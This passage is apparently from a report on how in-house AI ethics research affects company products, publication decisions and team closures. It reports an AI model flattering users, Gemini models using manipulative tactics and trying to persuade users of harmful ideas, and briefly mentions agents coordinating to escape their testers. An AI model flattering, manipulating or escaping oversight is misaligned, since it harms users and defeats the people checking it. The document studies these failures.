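where ε is the amount of inequality one is prepared to tolerate. For Black men against white women the ratio is 0.365/0.635, or about 0.57. If ε is 0.2, the model clearly fails. But the overall gap between Black and white people, roughly 46 to 54, gives a ratio of 0.85, which passes. Somebody has to choose ε, and the formula gives no help with that.

Yee and colleagues suspected that contrast was part of the cause, since light skin stands out against the dark backgrounds common in these photos. When the model scored each photo separately, Black men tended to score higher than white men, the reverse of the earlier result. They also found that the software amplified small differences in scores. Two people in a photo often had nearly equal scores, but the software always chose the higher-scoring one, so the other was cropped out every time the photo was posted.

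The cropping tool did not seem to favor women's bodies over their heads. In a sample of 100 photos of each sex, no more than three crops missed the head, and those focused on things like the number on a sports shirt.

Yee and colleagues argued that this didn't settle the matter. People who see a woman's body without her head on their timeline don't know that a shirt number caused the crop, and the picture demeans her whatever the cause. Parity also treats all photos alike, though being cropped out of a picture of software engineers means something different from being cropped out of a picture of criminals. They thought the basic mistake was assuming that every photo has a best crop that a machine can predict. They considered ways to repair the tool, such as choosing the focus at random in proportion to the scores, but recommended removing it and letting users choose the crop.

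Twitter did so, testing uncropped photos with a small group in March 2021 and extending them to everyone in May. It said that cropping was "a decision best made by people". On the scale of influence, this was a thorough mitigation because it removed the source of the problem. It probably cost Twitter very little, since nobody paid for the cropping and many users like bigger pictures.

The timing weakens the researchers' claim to the credit. Twitter promised in October 2020 to rely less on the tool, and they collected their photos in November. Users and the press therefore got the company to act. The researchers may have helped turn a vague promise of "more choices" into complete removal, but there is no direct evidence of this. It is still the clearest success on record, because a company's own staff published unflattering evidence about its product, along with the code, and the company did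 what they recommended. (Elon Musk closed the ethics team the following year.)

### Microsoft and emotion recognition

In June 2022, Microsoft stopped offering new customers its software for inferring emotions from faces, and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. It also withdrew features for inferring age and sex. Natasha Crampton, who ran the Office of Responsible AI, explained that experts inside and outside the company had pointed to the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are, and had questioned whether such software works equally well across regions and groups of people.

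This was a bigger step than Twitter's because Microsoft was withdrawing something it sold. It counts as narrowing a product, but comes close to stopping it. Microsoft kept the technology for Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people. The cost is hard to judge because Microsoft didn't publish sales figures for the features, but they must have been a tiny part of its cloud business.

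The in-house staff can reasonably claim some credit, since Microsoft made the change as part of a new internal standard that had taken about two years to write, and no law yet required it. But outside critics had long made the same case. In a large 2019 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others found that facial movements are an unreliable guide to feelings, and the EU's draft AI Act of April 2021 proposed special rules for emotion recognition. Most likely the critics supplied the argument and the internal standard gave Microsoft an occasion to act on it. The company was not always so receptive, and its product staff disregarded their ethics team's advice on an image generator.

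### Letting Claude end a conversation

Anthropic employs researchers who study model welfare, or whether an AI system could have interests that people ought to respect. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company tested how the model reacted to abusive requests. Claude avoided harmful tasks and showed what looked like distress when users kept pressing for material such as sexual content involving children. It tended to end such conversations in simulations that allowed it to.

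In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations in its chat app. Claude may use it only as a last resort, after repeatedly trying to redirect the user, or when the user asks it to end the chat. It is not supposed to end a chat when someone might be about to hurt themselves or others. The user can start a new conversation immediately.

Letting Claude end conversations counts as a mitigation only if there was any harm to mitigate, and Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. The evidence that in-house research caused the change is stronger than in the Twitter or Microsoft cases. The research came first, Anthropic gave it as the main reason, and no regulator or newspaper was campaigning for chatbots to be able to end conversations.

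But the change had very little downside for Anthropic, since hardly any ordinary user will notice it. It is good evidence that ethics research can prompt a product change, but it gives very little reason to think Anthropic would accept a change with serious downsides for the same reason.

### Flattery and emotional reliance at OpenAI

Sometimes researchers have a good measure but a company doesn't use it. By 2023, researchers at Anthropic had published ways to measure flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that praised users for almost anything, including some dangerous decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

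OpenAI later admitted that none of its launch tests had tracked flattery. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because other results were good and users in a trial had liked it. It made flattery part of its launch review only after the public embarrassment.

OpenAI handled emotional reliance in a similar way, but with more research behind it. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. That October, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models and said an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in this area by about 80%.

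That is a real mitigation, and it probably had some commercial cost, because people who rely on a chatbot use it a lot. It is much harder to credit the researchers with it, because the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued OpenAI in August over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company was under heavy public pressure by the time it changed its tests. The study probably influenced what OpenAI measured, while the lawsuit probably affected how quickly it made the change.

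Google also reported "specific gains in reducing sycophancy" in Gemini 3. DeepMind's ethicists have worked on flattery for years, but Google doesn't say whether their work contributed.

### Manipulation at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's research on manipulation has gone further through the stages than most, and its history is well documented. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguished manipulation from rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasons. By their definition, an AI's output is manipulative if it meets all of these conditions:

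- it is likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour;
- it does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information;
- it is likely to undermine their ability to decide for themselves.

They also distinguished harmful outcomes from a harmful process. Honest persuasion can have a bad outcome, as when someone gives a child a nutritious meal without knowing about an allergy. A chatbot that frightens a man into a sensible investment has wronged him even if he makes money. They argued that existing safeguards paid too much attention to outcomes and too little to process, and they proposed remedies for the process, including changes to training and classifiers that detect manipulation.

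In September 2025 Google added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the counterpart to OpenAI's written thresholds. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that this addition "builds on and operationalizes" the company's research. A model reaches the new threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm.

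Google left out the half of the research that the researchers had emphasised. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the framework "focuses on outcome harms" because it is about capabilities. This is somewhat reasonable, since a framework for catastrophes can't have a threshold for every unfair argument, but the omission had an effect almost immediately.

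In one of two kinds of test on Gemini 3 Pro, Google counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, mostly in conversations with a chatbot playing the user. Gemini 3 Pro used these tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, even when it was instructed only to help the user reach a decision.

The other test measured whether manipulation worked on 610 participants in Britain. Some talked to a chatbot that was told to persuade them and allowed to manipulate them, while others read flashcards with common arguments. Researchers recorded changes in their opinions and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a cause. Both Gemini models had a larger effect than the flashcards on most measures, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold and released it.

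The threshold depends mainly on the test with people, so a model can try to manipulate users more often and still pass, as long as it isn't shown to manipulate them more effectively. Under the 2024 paper's view of harm, Gemini 3 Pro had probably got worse. Google promised to keep monitoring the behaviour and to explore mitigations.

The test with people may also have been too small. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, pointed out that the odds on one measure of changed opinions had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margin of error was so wide that even this could be chance. They think Gemini 3 Pro probably is more persuasive, which is a reasonable guess, but results this imprecise can't rule out much in either direction.

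Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card for the next version, reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 20 in 100 flashcard readers changed their minds, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives 0.9, so about 47 in 100 would change their minds after talking to the chatbot. Google says the result is below the level that would trigger an alert. Neither report states that level in its text, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

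Kowal and colleagues, publishing through the research organisation FAR.AI, also tested how often models would try to persuade a user of clearly harmful things when told to, such as that violence or abuse was a good idea. The threshold doesn't cover this. Gemini 3 Pro tried almost every time, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and under 10% for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75% with a plainer instruction, and to about 25% when the model reasoned for longer.

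Outside testers working with Google had found few overtly harmful responses to about 75,000 prompts on subjects like extremism. They may have asked different things or counted differently. Google also says it tests safeguards on dangerous topics separately from its manipulation research, so the failure was in making the model refuse, not in the threshold. The other companies' results show that Google could have done better. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers in April 2025, and its model still refused far more often than Google's.

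Google's measurement of manipulation has since become much more serious. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) described nine studies with over 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The studies included simulated investments and choices of dietary supplements, and the AI was least effective at manipulating people on health. Its success in one field did not predict success in another, which suggests that Google can't test one field and assume the rest are fine. Google released the materials so that others could run the same studies.

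The manipulation threshold is still "exploratory" in the April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model that reached it would need safeguards and a written argument that the remaining risk was acceptable, and "the appropriate governance function" would have to agree before release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research group GovAI, objects that Google doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The April version also introduced a lower tier for significant but less than severe harm. Google created such tiers for weapons and for models that might evade human control, but not for manipulation, which would have suited one well.

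The research has reached the second level of influence, because Google adopted a measure and attached a threshold to it. So far, though, Google doesn't appear to have changed, delayed or narrowed any release because of the results. In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a DeepMind representative who was asked what Google was doing to limit the danger answered that it was tracking the capability and had developed new tests. Google has also paid for large studies, which is more than most companies do.

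DeepMind's researchers clearly deserve credit for the manipulation tests. Google's reports cite the 2024 paper as the basis for them, and King thanks El-Sayed and Akbulut, among others, for the later studies. Google published the first version of its framework a month after the paper and the second in February 2025, but neither had a threshold for manipulation. Google added a threshold two months after the EU's code of practice, which it signed, listed harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. xAI, which had signed the code's safety chapter, also covers harmful manipulation in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The most likely explanation is that regulation put manipulation on the list of risks and the research determined how Google tests for it.

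Google's latest model seems to continue the pattern. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about eleven pages on assessing the model against the manipulation threshold, but its chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cyberattacks and weapons and none for manipulation. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google at first restricted Argon to vetted cyber defenders, but this was evidently out of concern about hacking.

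## Who decides what ethics researchers may publish

AI companies generally require staff to get approval before publishing research, so managers can hold back findings they don't like. Google did publish the finding that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, which is how outsiders know about it.

Publishing gives ethics researchers influence because a company finds it harder to ignore a problem that outsiders know about. In February 2018 Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, and Joy Buolamwini, a student at MIT, published a study of software that guesses people's sex from photos. Products from IBM and Microsoft were nearly perfect on white men but often wrong about Black women. Both companies issued contrite statements (Simonite 2021, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*). Gebru had given her managers little warning that the study covered Microsoft,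 but she faced only some questions from a product manager.

Companies can also adopt methods that researchers publish. The model cards that companies now issue with new models come from a paper that Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and seven colleagues released in January 2019, when Mitchell and Gebru worked at Google. Google's cloud division then adopted the idea for its products.

Letting ethics researchers publish also helps companies hire them. Many come from universities, where careers depend on published work, and may want to go back.

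### What reviewers check

Suppose an ethicist wants to publish a study of how her company's chatbot flatters people. A reviewer will normally check whether the paper reveals trade secrets, such as how engineers trained the model, or users' private conversations. The reviewer may also check its accuracy, and a lawyer may object if it wrongly says the company broke the law.

These grounds are reasonable and would apply equally if she had found no flattery. A reviewer who demands a change only because the result is unwelcome is protecting the company's reputation.

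Google added a further step in 2020. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing any of dozens of "sensitive topics", including face analysis, China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes changes to three papers that year:

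- A senior manager told the authors of a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though without hiding the real challenges. Their draft had raised concerns about disinformation and political polarisation. The published version says such systems can promote accurate information and fairness, and it no longer mentions YouTube.
- The authors of a paper on understanding foreign languages softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.
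- A third group found that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, they removed a discussion of the legal risks.

Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the third paper, later told hundreds of colleagues that lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". Google replied that it had no problem with the topic and had edited the paper because it used some legal terms inaccurately, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). That could explain why the lawyers deleted the word "breach", but not why they changed "concerns", which isn't a legal term.

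### The paper on large language models

In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, but nobody had invited Gebru and Mitchell's Ethical AI team. That month Gebru began a paper on the models' risks with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and brought in Mitchell and other members of the Ethical AI team. They called it "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" because a language model can repeat patterns of words without reference to their meaning.

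The paper reported no new experiments. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises the four risks it covered:

- Training uses a great deal of energy and money, so rich organisations get most of the benefit while climate change hurts marginalised communities most.
- The training data is too large for anyone to check, so racist and abusive language gets in.
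- Work on these models takes effort away from systems that might understand language, or that could do well with less data.
- The text is so fluent that it can easily fool people, for example with false claims about an election.

Google already used one such model, BERT, in its search engine. Gebru had told the communications department about the paper, and when she mentioned it to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, he replied that he would learn from reading it. Google approved the paper on 8 October, a day after she submitted it for internal review, according to Vice.

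In November an executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Kacholia sent a list of objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and told him to read it aloud to her without giving her a copy. Gebru never learned who had written it. She offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and set up a more open process. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team could manage without her. She also emailed an internal list for women, where she accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and urged its members to stop writing documents about diversity. The next day Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment, citing parts of her email to the list.

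### Two accounts of Gebru's departure

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published Gebru's email to a mailing list and Dean's message to staff. Dean wrote that Gebru had resigned. He said the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline, rather than the required two weeks, and that it "ignored too much relevant research" on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru said Google had fired her, and she blamed censorship and racism.

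The two sides mostly agree about what happened. Gebru offered to leave later if Google refused her conditions, and Google made her leave immediately. Calling that a resignation is a stretch, and Vice argues that California law would treat it as a dismissal.

Dean's procedural objection is weak. Protesting employees published data showing that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41% came after it. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review".

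Dean's scientific objection is better, but it can't explain why Google demanded a retraction and refused to discuss changes. He later told staff that it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring more accurate figures. If he was right, the paper should have been corrected, and Gebru had asked how to revise it. The draft already mentioned some research on smaller models and on measuring bias, and the conference's reviewers accepted it.

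Simonite could not establish who had wanted to stop the paper or why. One employee told him that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising, Google's main business. Others suspected a turf war between responsible AI teams, and Gebru had also clashed with managers over diversity. The case shows that executives could withdraw approval for a paper without naming the reviewers, but it is weaker evidence that they did so to protect a product.

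Google couldn't stop Bender, a tenured university professor, from publishing the paper. It came out in 2021 and became one of the best known in the field, probably in part because Google tried to suppress it. It lists "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as an author because, according to Mitchell, Google had ordered her to remove her real name.

### Mitchell, Bengio and Google's promises

Mitchell had used a script to search her work email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, saying she had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity. Many employers would dismiss someone for copying such files, whatever her motive, but Mitchell's dismissal also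 removed Gebru's most senior defender on the team.

Bengio, whom both women considered an ally, resigned in April. Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021) reported in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* that he didn't mention the dispute in his farewell email, but that Google had cut his responsibilities in February, when it put the team under Marian Croak.

The affair damaged Google's standing among academics. VentureBeat (2020) reported that some researchers were refusing to review the company's AI papers. According to Simonite, Luke Stark, who researches AI's social effects at the University of Western Ontario, refused a $60,000 Google grant, and a leading conference on fairness dropped the company as a sponsor. Dean admitted that Google had taken a "reputational hit".

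Google promised to change its review of papers by mid-2021. Managers were testing a questionnaire to identify risky projects, and said most papers would need no extra vetting. Zoubin Ghahramani, the research director whom Dean had asked to clarify the rules, told staff they had to be comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research. But a Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams, which sounds like tighter control.

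A year later, Google would not tell Tech Brew whether it had changed the process. Alex Hanna, who had left the Ethical AI team in February 2022 to join Gebru's new research institute, called the approval process "arduous" and said a paper's reception depended on who reviewed it.

Hanna also said that Croak's promised doubling of the ethics research staff, to 200 people, "definitely hasn't happened". Croak said the teams were still growing, but Google does not appear to have published any figures since. It later moved these teams to DeepMind, so a current headcount would not show whether the promise was kept.

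### Stricter rules at DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says DeepMind could delay "strategic" papers on generative AI for up to six months and barred others. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says the company held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, as well as work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models.

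According to *Shifting Tides*, a blog post on the newspaper's report, DeepMind responded that its rules let researchers know early what they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

Much of this is ordinary commercial caution. Google published the design that OpenAI later used to build its GPT models, so it has an obvious reason not to help a rival like that again. A six-month delay does little harm to most technical papers, but it matters more for a study of a chatbot's effects on its users, because the company may have replaced the model by the time the study comes out. Publishing hundreds of papers doesn't rebut the scientists' complaint about DeepMind's handling of unflattering results, which concerned papers that never came out.

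### Economists at OpenAI

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024 partly because he wanted to publish more freely. He accepted that a company could reasonably set some limits but said OpenAI's had become too restrictive for him. Fortune (2024) noted that he was not the first person there to have trouble over research. Chief executive Sam Altman had earlier criticised Helen Toner, a board member, for a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

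The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. He wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which drew on a Wired investigation. Four sources told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms, and that at least one other team member had left.

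OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. That is a fair aim, but working on a problem does not justify withholding research about it.

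OpenAI has since published at least one result that doesn't help its sales. A report it released in 2026 found no correlation between how much companies used AI and their revenue per employee. It also included a chart showing that business use of OpenAI's products stopped growing in late 2025. Fortune (2026) described the first finding as "buried" in the report. In her post about the report, OpenAI's chief financial officer highlighted how much junior employees used AI. OpenAI can still choose which findings to promote, even when it publishes unwelcome ones.

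OpenAI now also brings in university economists part-time to lead their own work. They can object with less risk than Cunningham could, because they also have their university jobs.

### How much control a company should have

A company has good reasons to review its researchers' papers before publication. The researchers see user data and unreleased models that outsiders don't, and a paper on an unfixed security flaw could help attackers. What employees write can also become evidence in court. And if managers could never refuse publication, they might stop funding research that could embarrass them, and then nobody would learn about the harms that research would have found.

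One argument against letting companies decide is that outsiders often can't repeat the research, because only the company has the data. Meredith Whittaker, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, told Vice that companies "can spike any research they want". Managers who silence critics may also miss information they need. While trying to save the parrots paper, Mitchell argued that publishing it would help Google show that it could police itself.

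The best compromise is to let companies delay papers for a short, fixed time and refuse them only on grounds listed in advance, such as privacy and trade secrets. Reviewers would give the authors signed, written reasons. If the company only disagreed with a conclusion, the authors could publish without the company's name. Managers would still commission awkward studies if they valued the answers, though probably fewer than now. In April 2021 several founding editors of an AI ethics journal proposed a related rule, that industry researchers disclose who vetted their work and how.

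When Google was preparing to move its responsibility team to global affairs in August 2026, it assured the researchers that it would still support outside publication. But a company can support publication in general and still refuse a particular paper. In 2020, Google researchers had to consult policy staff before studying a sensitive topic. After the move, the researchers and the policy staff would belong to the same division, so an objection from policy could come from a researcher's own boss.

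### What readers can infer

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company runs 100 studies of its products, and 50 find a serious problem. It publishes 40 of the reassuring studies and 10 of the unwelcome ones. Readers see 50 papers, 80% of them reassuring, although only half the studies were. Of the 50 unpublished studies, 40 found a serious problem. Readers who know that this company studied a harm and published nothing should therefore expect bad news, but usually they don't know that the study exists.

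Unwelcome findings, such as those in Twitter's study of its cropping tool, deserve more trust than reassuring ones because the company had a reason to hold them back. A paper's data is also more reliable than its tone, since Google's reviewers in 2020 often changed the wording and left the main results alone. A co-author at a university is another good sign, because the company can't order her to withdraw.

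The most informative results come from tests that a company commits to in advance and repeats for every model. Readers would notice if Google left its manipulation test out of the next Gemini report, but they would never hear of a one-off study that a manager had rejected.

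## How units are split up, dispersed or closed

When managers reject a study, the team that did it is at least still there to try again. Several companies have since broken up the team itself. Journalists tend to write that a company has "axed" or "disbanded" its ethicists, which can mean three different things. Suppose an ethicist runs a flattery test on every new version of a chatbot:

- The company dismisses her. The test stops unless a colleague knows how to run it.
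- The company reassigns her, perhaps to the team that builds the chatbot's app. She may find it easier to get flattery fixed there, but her new manager may want her to work on something else.
- She leaves and the company doesn't replace her. The test may keep running automatically with nobody reading the scores.

Outsiders can easily miss an unfilled role because the company doesn't have to announce it. A single closure can also combine these events, as Microsoft's did.

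| Team or role | Date | Size | What happened to the staff | Where the duties went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | About two dozen | Mostly reassigned, without a guarantee of new jobs | Teams for particular issues |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | October 2022 to March 2023 | About 30 at its peak, then 7 | Most reassigned, the last 7 or so laid off | Product teams |
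| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | November 2022 | Small | Nearly all dismissed | No known successor |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Not public | Reassigned | Generative AI and infrastructure teams |
| OpenAI, mission alignment | February 2026 | 7 | Reassigned | Other teams |
| OpenAI, AI ethics lead | July 2026 | 1 | Left, not replaced | "A number of teams across research" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness (a safety team) | End of July 2026, disputed | Not public | Apparently no job losses | Separate leads for each danger |
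| OpenAI, head of safety reports | By October 2026 | 1 | Left, no successor named at first | Unclear |

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's team was largest in 2020, with about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. One of its tools was Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which product designers imagined how a product might hurt people and discussed this while they could still change it.

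In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven and moved most of the others to jobs elsewhere in the company. Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting where John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, explained why. He said the pressure from chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast was "very very high". One employee asked him to reconsider, saying the company's negative effects on society were significant. Montgomery replied that he probably wouldn't, because "the pressures remain the same", but he told staff that their team was "evolving" and would not go away.

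The Microsoft team lasted another five months. The remaining members found they were too few to carry out their plans, and on 6 March 2023 they learned on a video call that the company was eliminating the team. Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people at the time.

Montgomery's explanation is better evidence than most because he gave it privately and it didn't flatter his employer. It explains the October cut better than the March closure, which may also have been ordinary cost-cutting. The commercial stakes were high, since Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion in annual revenue.

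Microsoft said publicly that it had spent six years increasing the number of people in its product teams and Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. It kept that office and, according to *Microsoft eliminates its ethics and society unit*, teams that advise senior leaders on responsible AI and help put responsible AI tools into its cloud service. Microsoft therefore continued its ethics work after March 2023, but without the people who had helped designers apply its principles.

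In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written descriptions. The team found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images that were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". It warned that this could damage artists' livelihoods and Microsoft's brand. It also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they made.

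The memo proposed that Microsoft either block prompts that named living artists or set up a marketplace that offered an artist's work to anyone who searched for the artist's name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a handful of countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo.

Both statements can be true, because Microsoft could have made smaller changes. If it did, the memo led to a mitigation, though not the one its authors wanted. If the changes were trivial, the memo only informed the product team. Microsoft did not tell Platformer what it had changed, so it's hard to give the company much credit.

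The team's members said they generally tried to support product development, and the memo argued largely from the company's own interest in avoiding bad publicity, so the team does not seem to have been obstructive. Team members thought leaders had lost interest in long-term questions as Microsoft raced to ship AI tools before its rivals. Platformer points out that ethicists also create friction when they write down risks, because a court may later see the document.

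### Meta and Twitter

Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. A spokesman said the company remained committed to the team's goals but would pursue them through teams focused on specific issues. He expected most of the former members to do similar work elsewhere at Meta, though the company did not guarantee them jobs.

In November 2023, Meta split up the Responsible AI team it had set up in 2019, moving most of its members to the group that builds generative AI products and the rest to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would bring them closer to the development of its core products, and that they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. It is unclear how much influence the team still had by then. Business Insider had reported earlier that year that layoffs had left it "a shell of a team", and that it had to negotiate at length with other departments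 before putting any of its ideas into practice.

Twitter is the clearest case of dismissal. Elon Musk bought the company in late October 2022 and laid off about half the staff a week later, including all but one member of the machine-learning ethics team that had recommended removing the photo-cropping tool. He said he had no choice because Twitter was losing over $4 million a day. He gave this reason for the layoffs as a whole, and doesn't appear to have given one for closing this team. Twitter also didn't say who would take over the team's work.

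### OpenAI in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI reassigned some staff and others left, and most of them worked on safety rather than ethics. The company had already broken up two other safety teams in 2024.

In February, OpenAI moved the seven members of its mission alignment team to other teams and called this a routine reorganisation. Platformer reported that Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became "chief futurist". He has since left the company.

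Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July while the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president. The merger could help safety staff hear about new models earlier. But one executive now has to weigh safety against research progress, whereas two could have argued about it in front of the chief executive.

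Chloé Bakalar, the only dedicated ethicist, left OpenAI the same month. OpenAI made no public announcement, and the Financial Times first reported her departure in August. She declined to comment, so her reasons are unknown. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI dismissed her or meant to abolish her job, but it didn't fill the post. OpenAI has not said which team took on any of her projects, so outsiders can't tell which ones continued.

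OpenAI's Preparedness team tested models for catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and split its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with no apparent job losses. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

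Both sides describe separate leads for each danger, but they disagree over whether what remains is a team. Constantin objected in the original article that no single team now had an overview of all the dangers. OpenAI could answer that Jain has one, provided that she has the time and staff to assemble it. She would need an overview because the dangers overlap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were both a cybersecurity problem and a case of AI systems coordinating to escape their testers.

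David Robinson, whose team wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, had left by early October after three and a half years. He is the only person discussed here who has explained his departure at length. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted AI labs to run more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He doubted that new rules alone would be enough, and in a radio interview, Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said the company's "culture is broken". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and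 security practices.

Robinson complained about haste, not about how OpenAI was organised, and he did not say that the company had closed his team. But his departure still matters for the organisation because he was the main author of the current version of its Preparedness Framework, as 程 (2026) reported in *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开*. OpenAI plans to revise the framework, and he won't be there to object if the company weakens it.

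OpenAI dismissed some safety researchers that autumn for what it called a "breach of trust". The researchers said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). If they are right, the dismissals could do more harm than a reorganisation that moved many more people, because even well-placed staff have no influence if they keep quiet. A company is entitled to dismiss people for leaking secrets, though, and outsiders can't judge the case without knowing what the researchers disclosed.

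### What happened to the products afterwards

No company appears to have published a comparison of its products or reviews before and after it closed a team. The available evidence consists of later events, and it is usually impossible to tell whether the team would have changed them.

What happened after the team closed is best documented for Bing Image Creator. In October 2023, seven months after the closure, Microsoft moved the tool to DALL-E 3, which OpenAI had designed to refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, a measure close to the main mitigation in the memo. By then artists had sued the makers of other image generators, which suggests that the team had been right early but also that it probably wasn't the reason for the change.

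Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, tested the tool in his spare time and found that it also produced violent and sexualised images. He began reporting this inside the company in December 2023, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer protection agency. Within days of the press coverage, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had used. An ethics team close to the designers might have caught these problems sooner, but its warnings might have changed little, as with the earlier memo.

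Microsoft's oversight of AI did not end when it closed an AI ethics team. In 2023 the company had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, over a third of them full time, and it counted more than 400 the next year. It also continued to review sensitive uses of AI. It is unclear whether anyone took over the closed team's work with designers.

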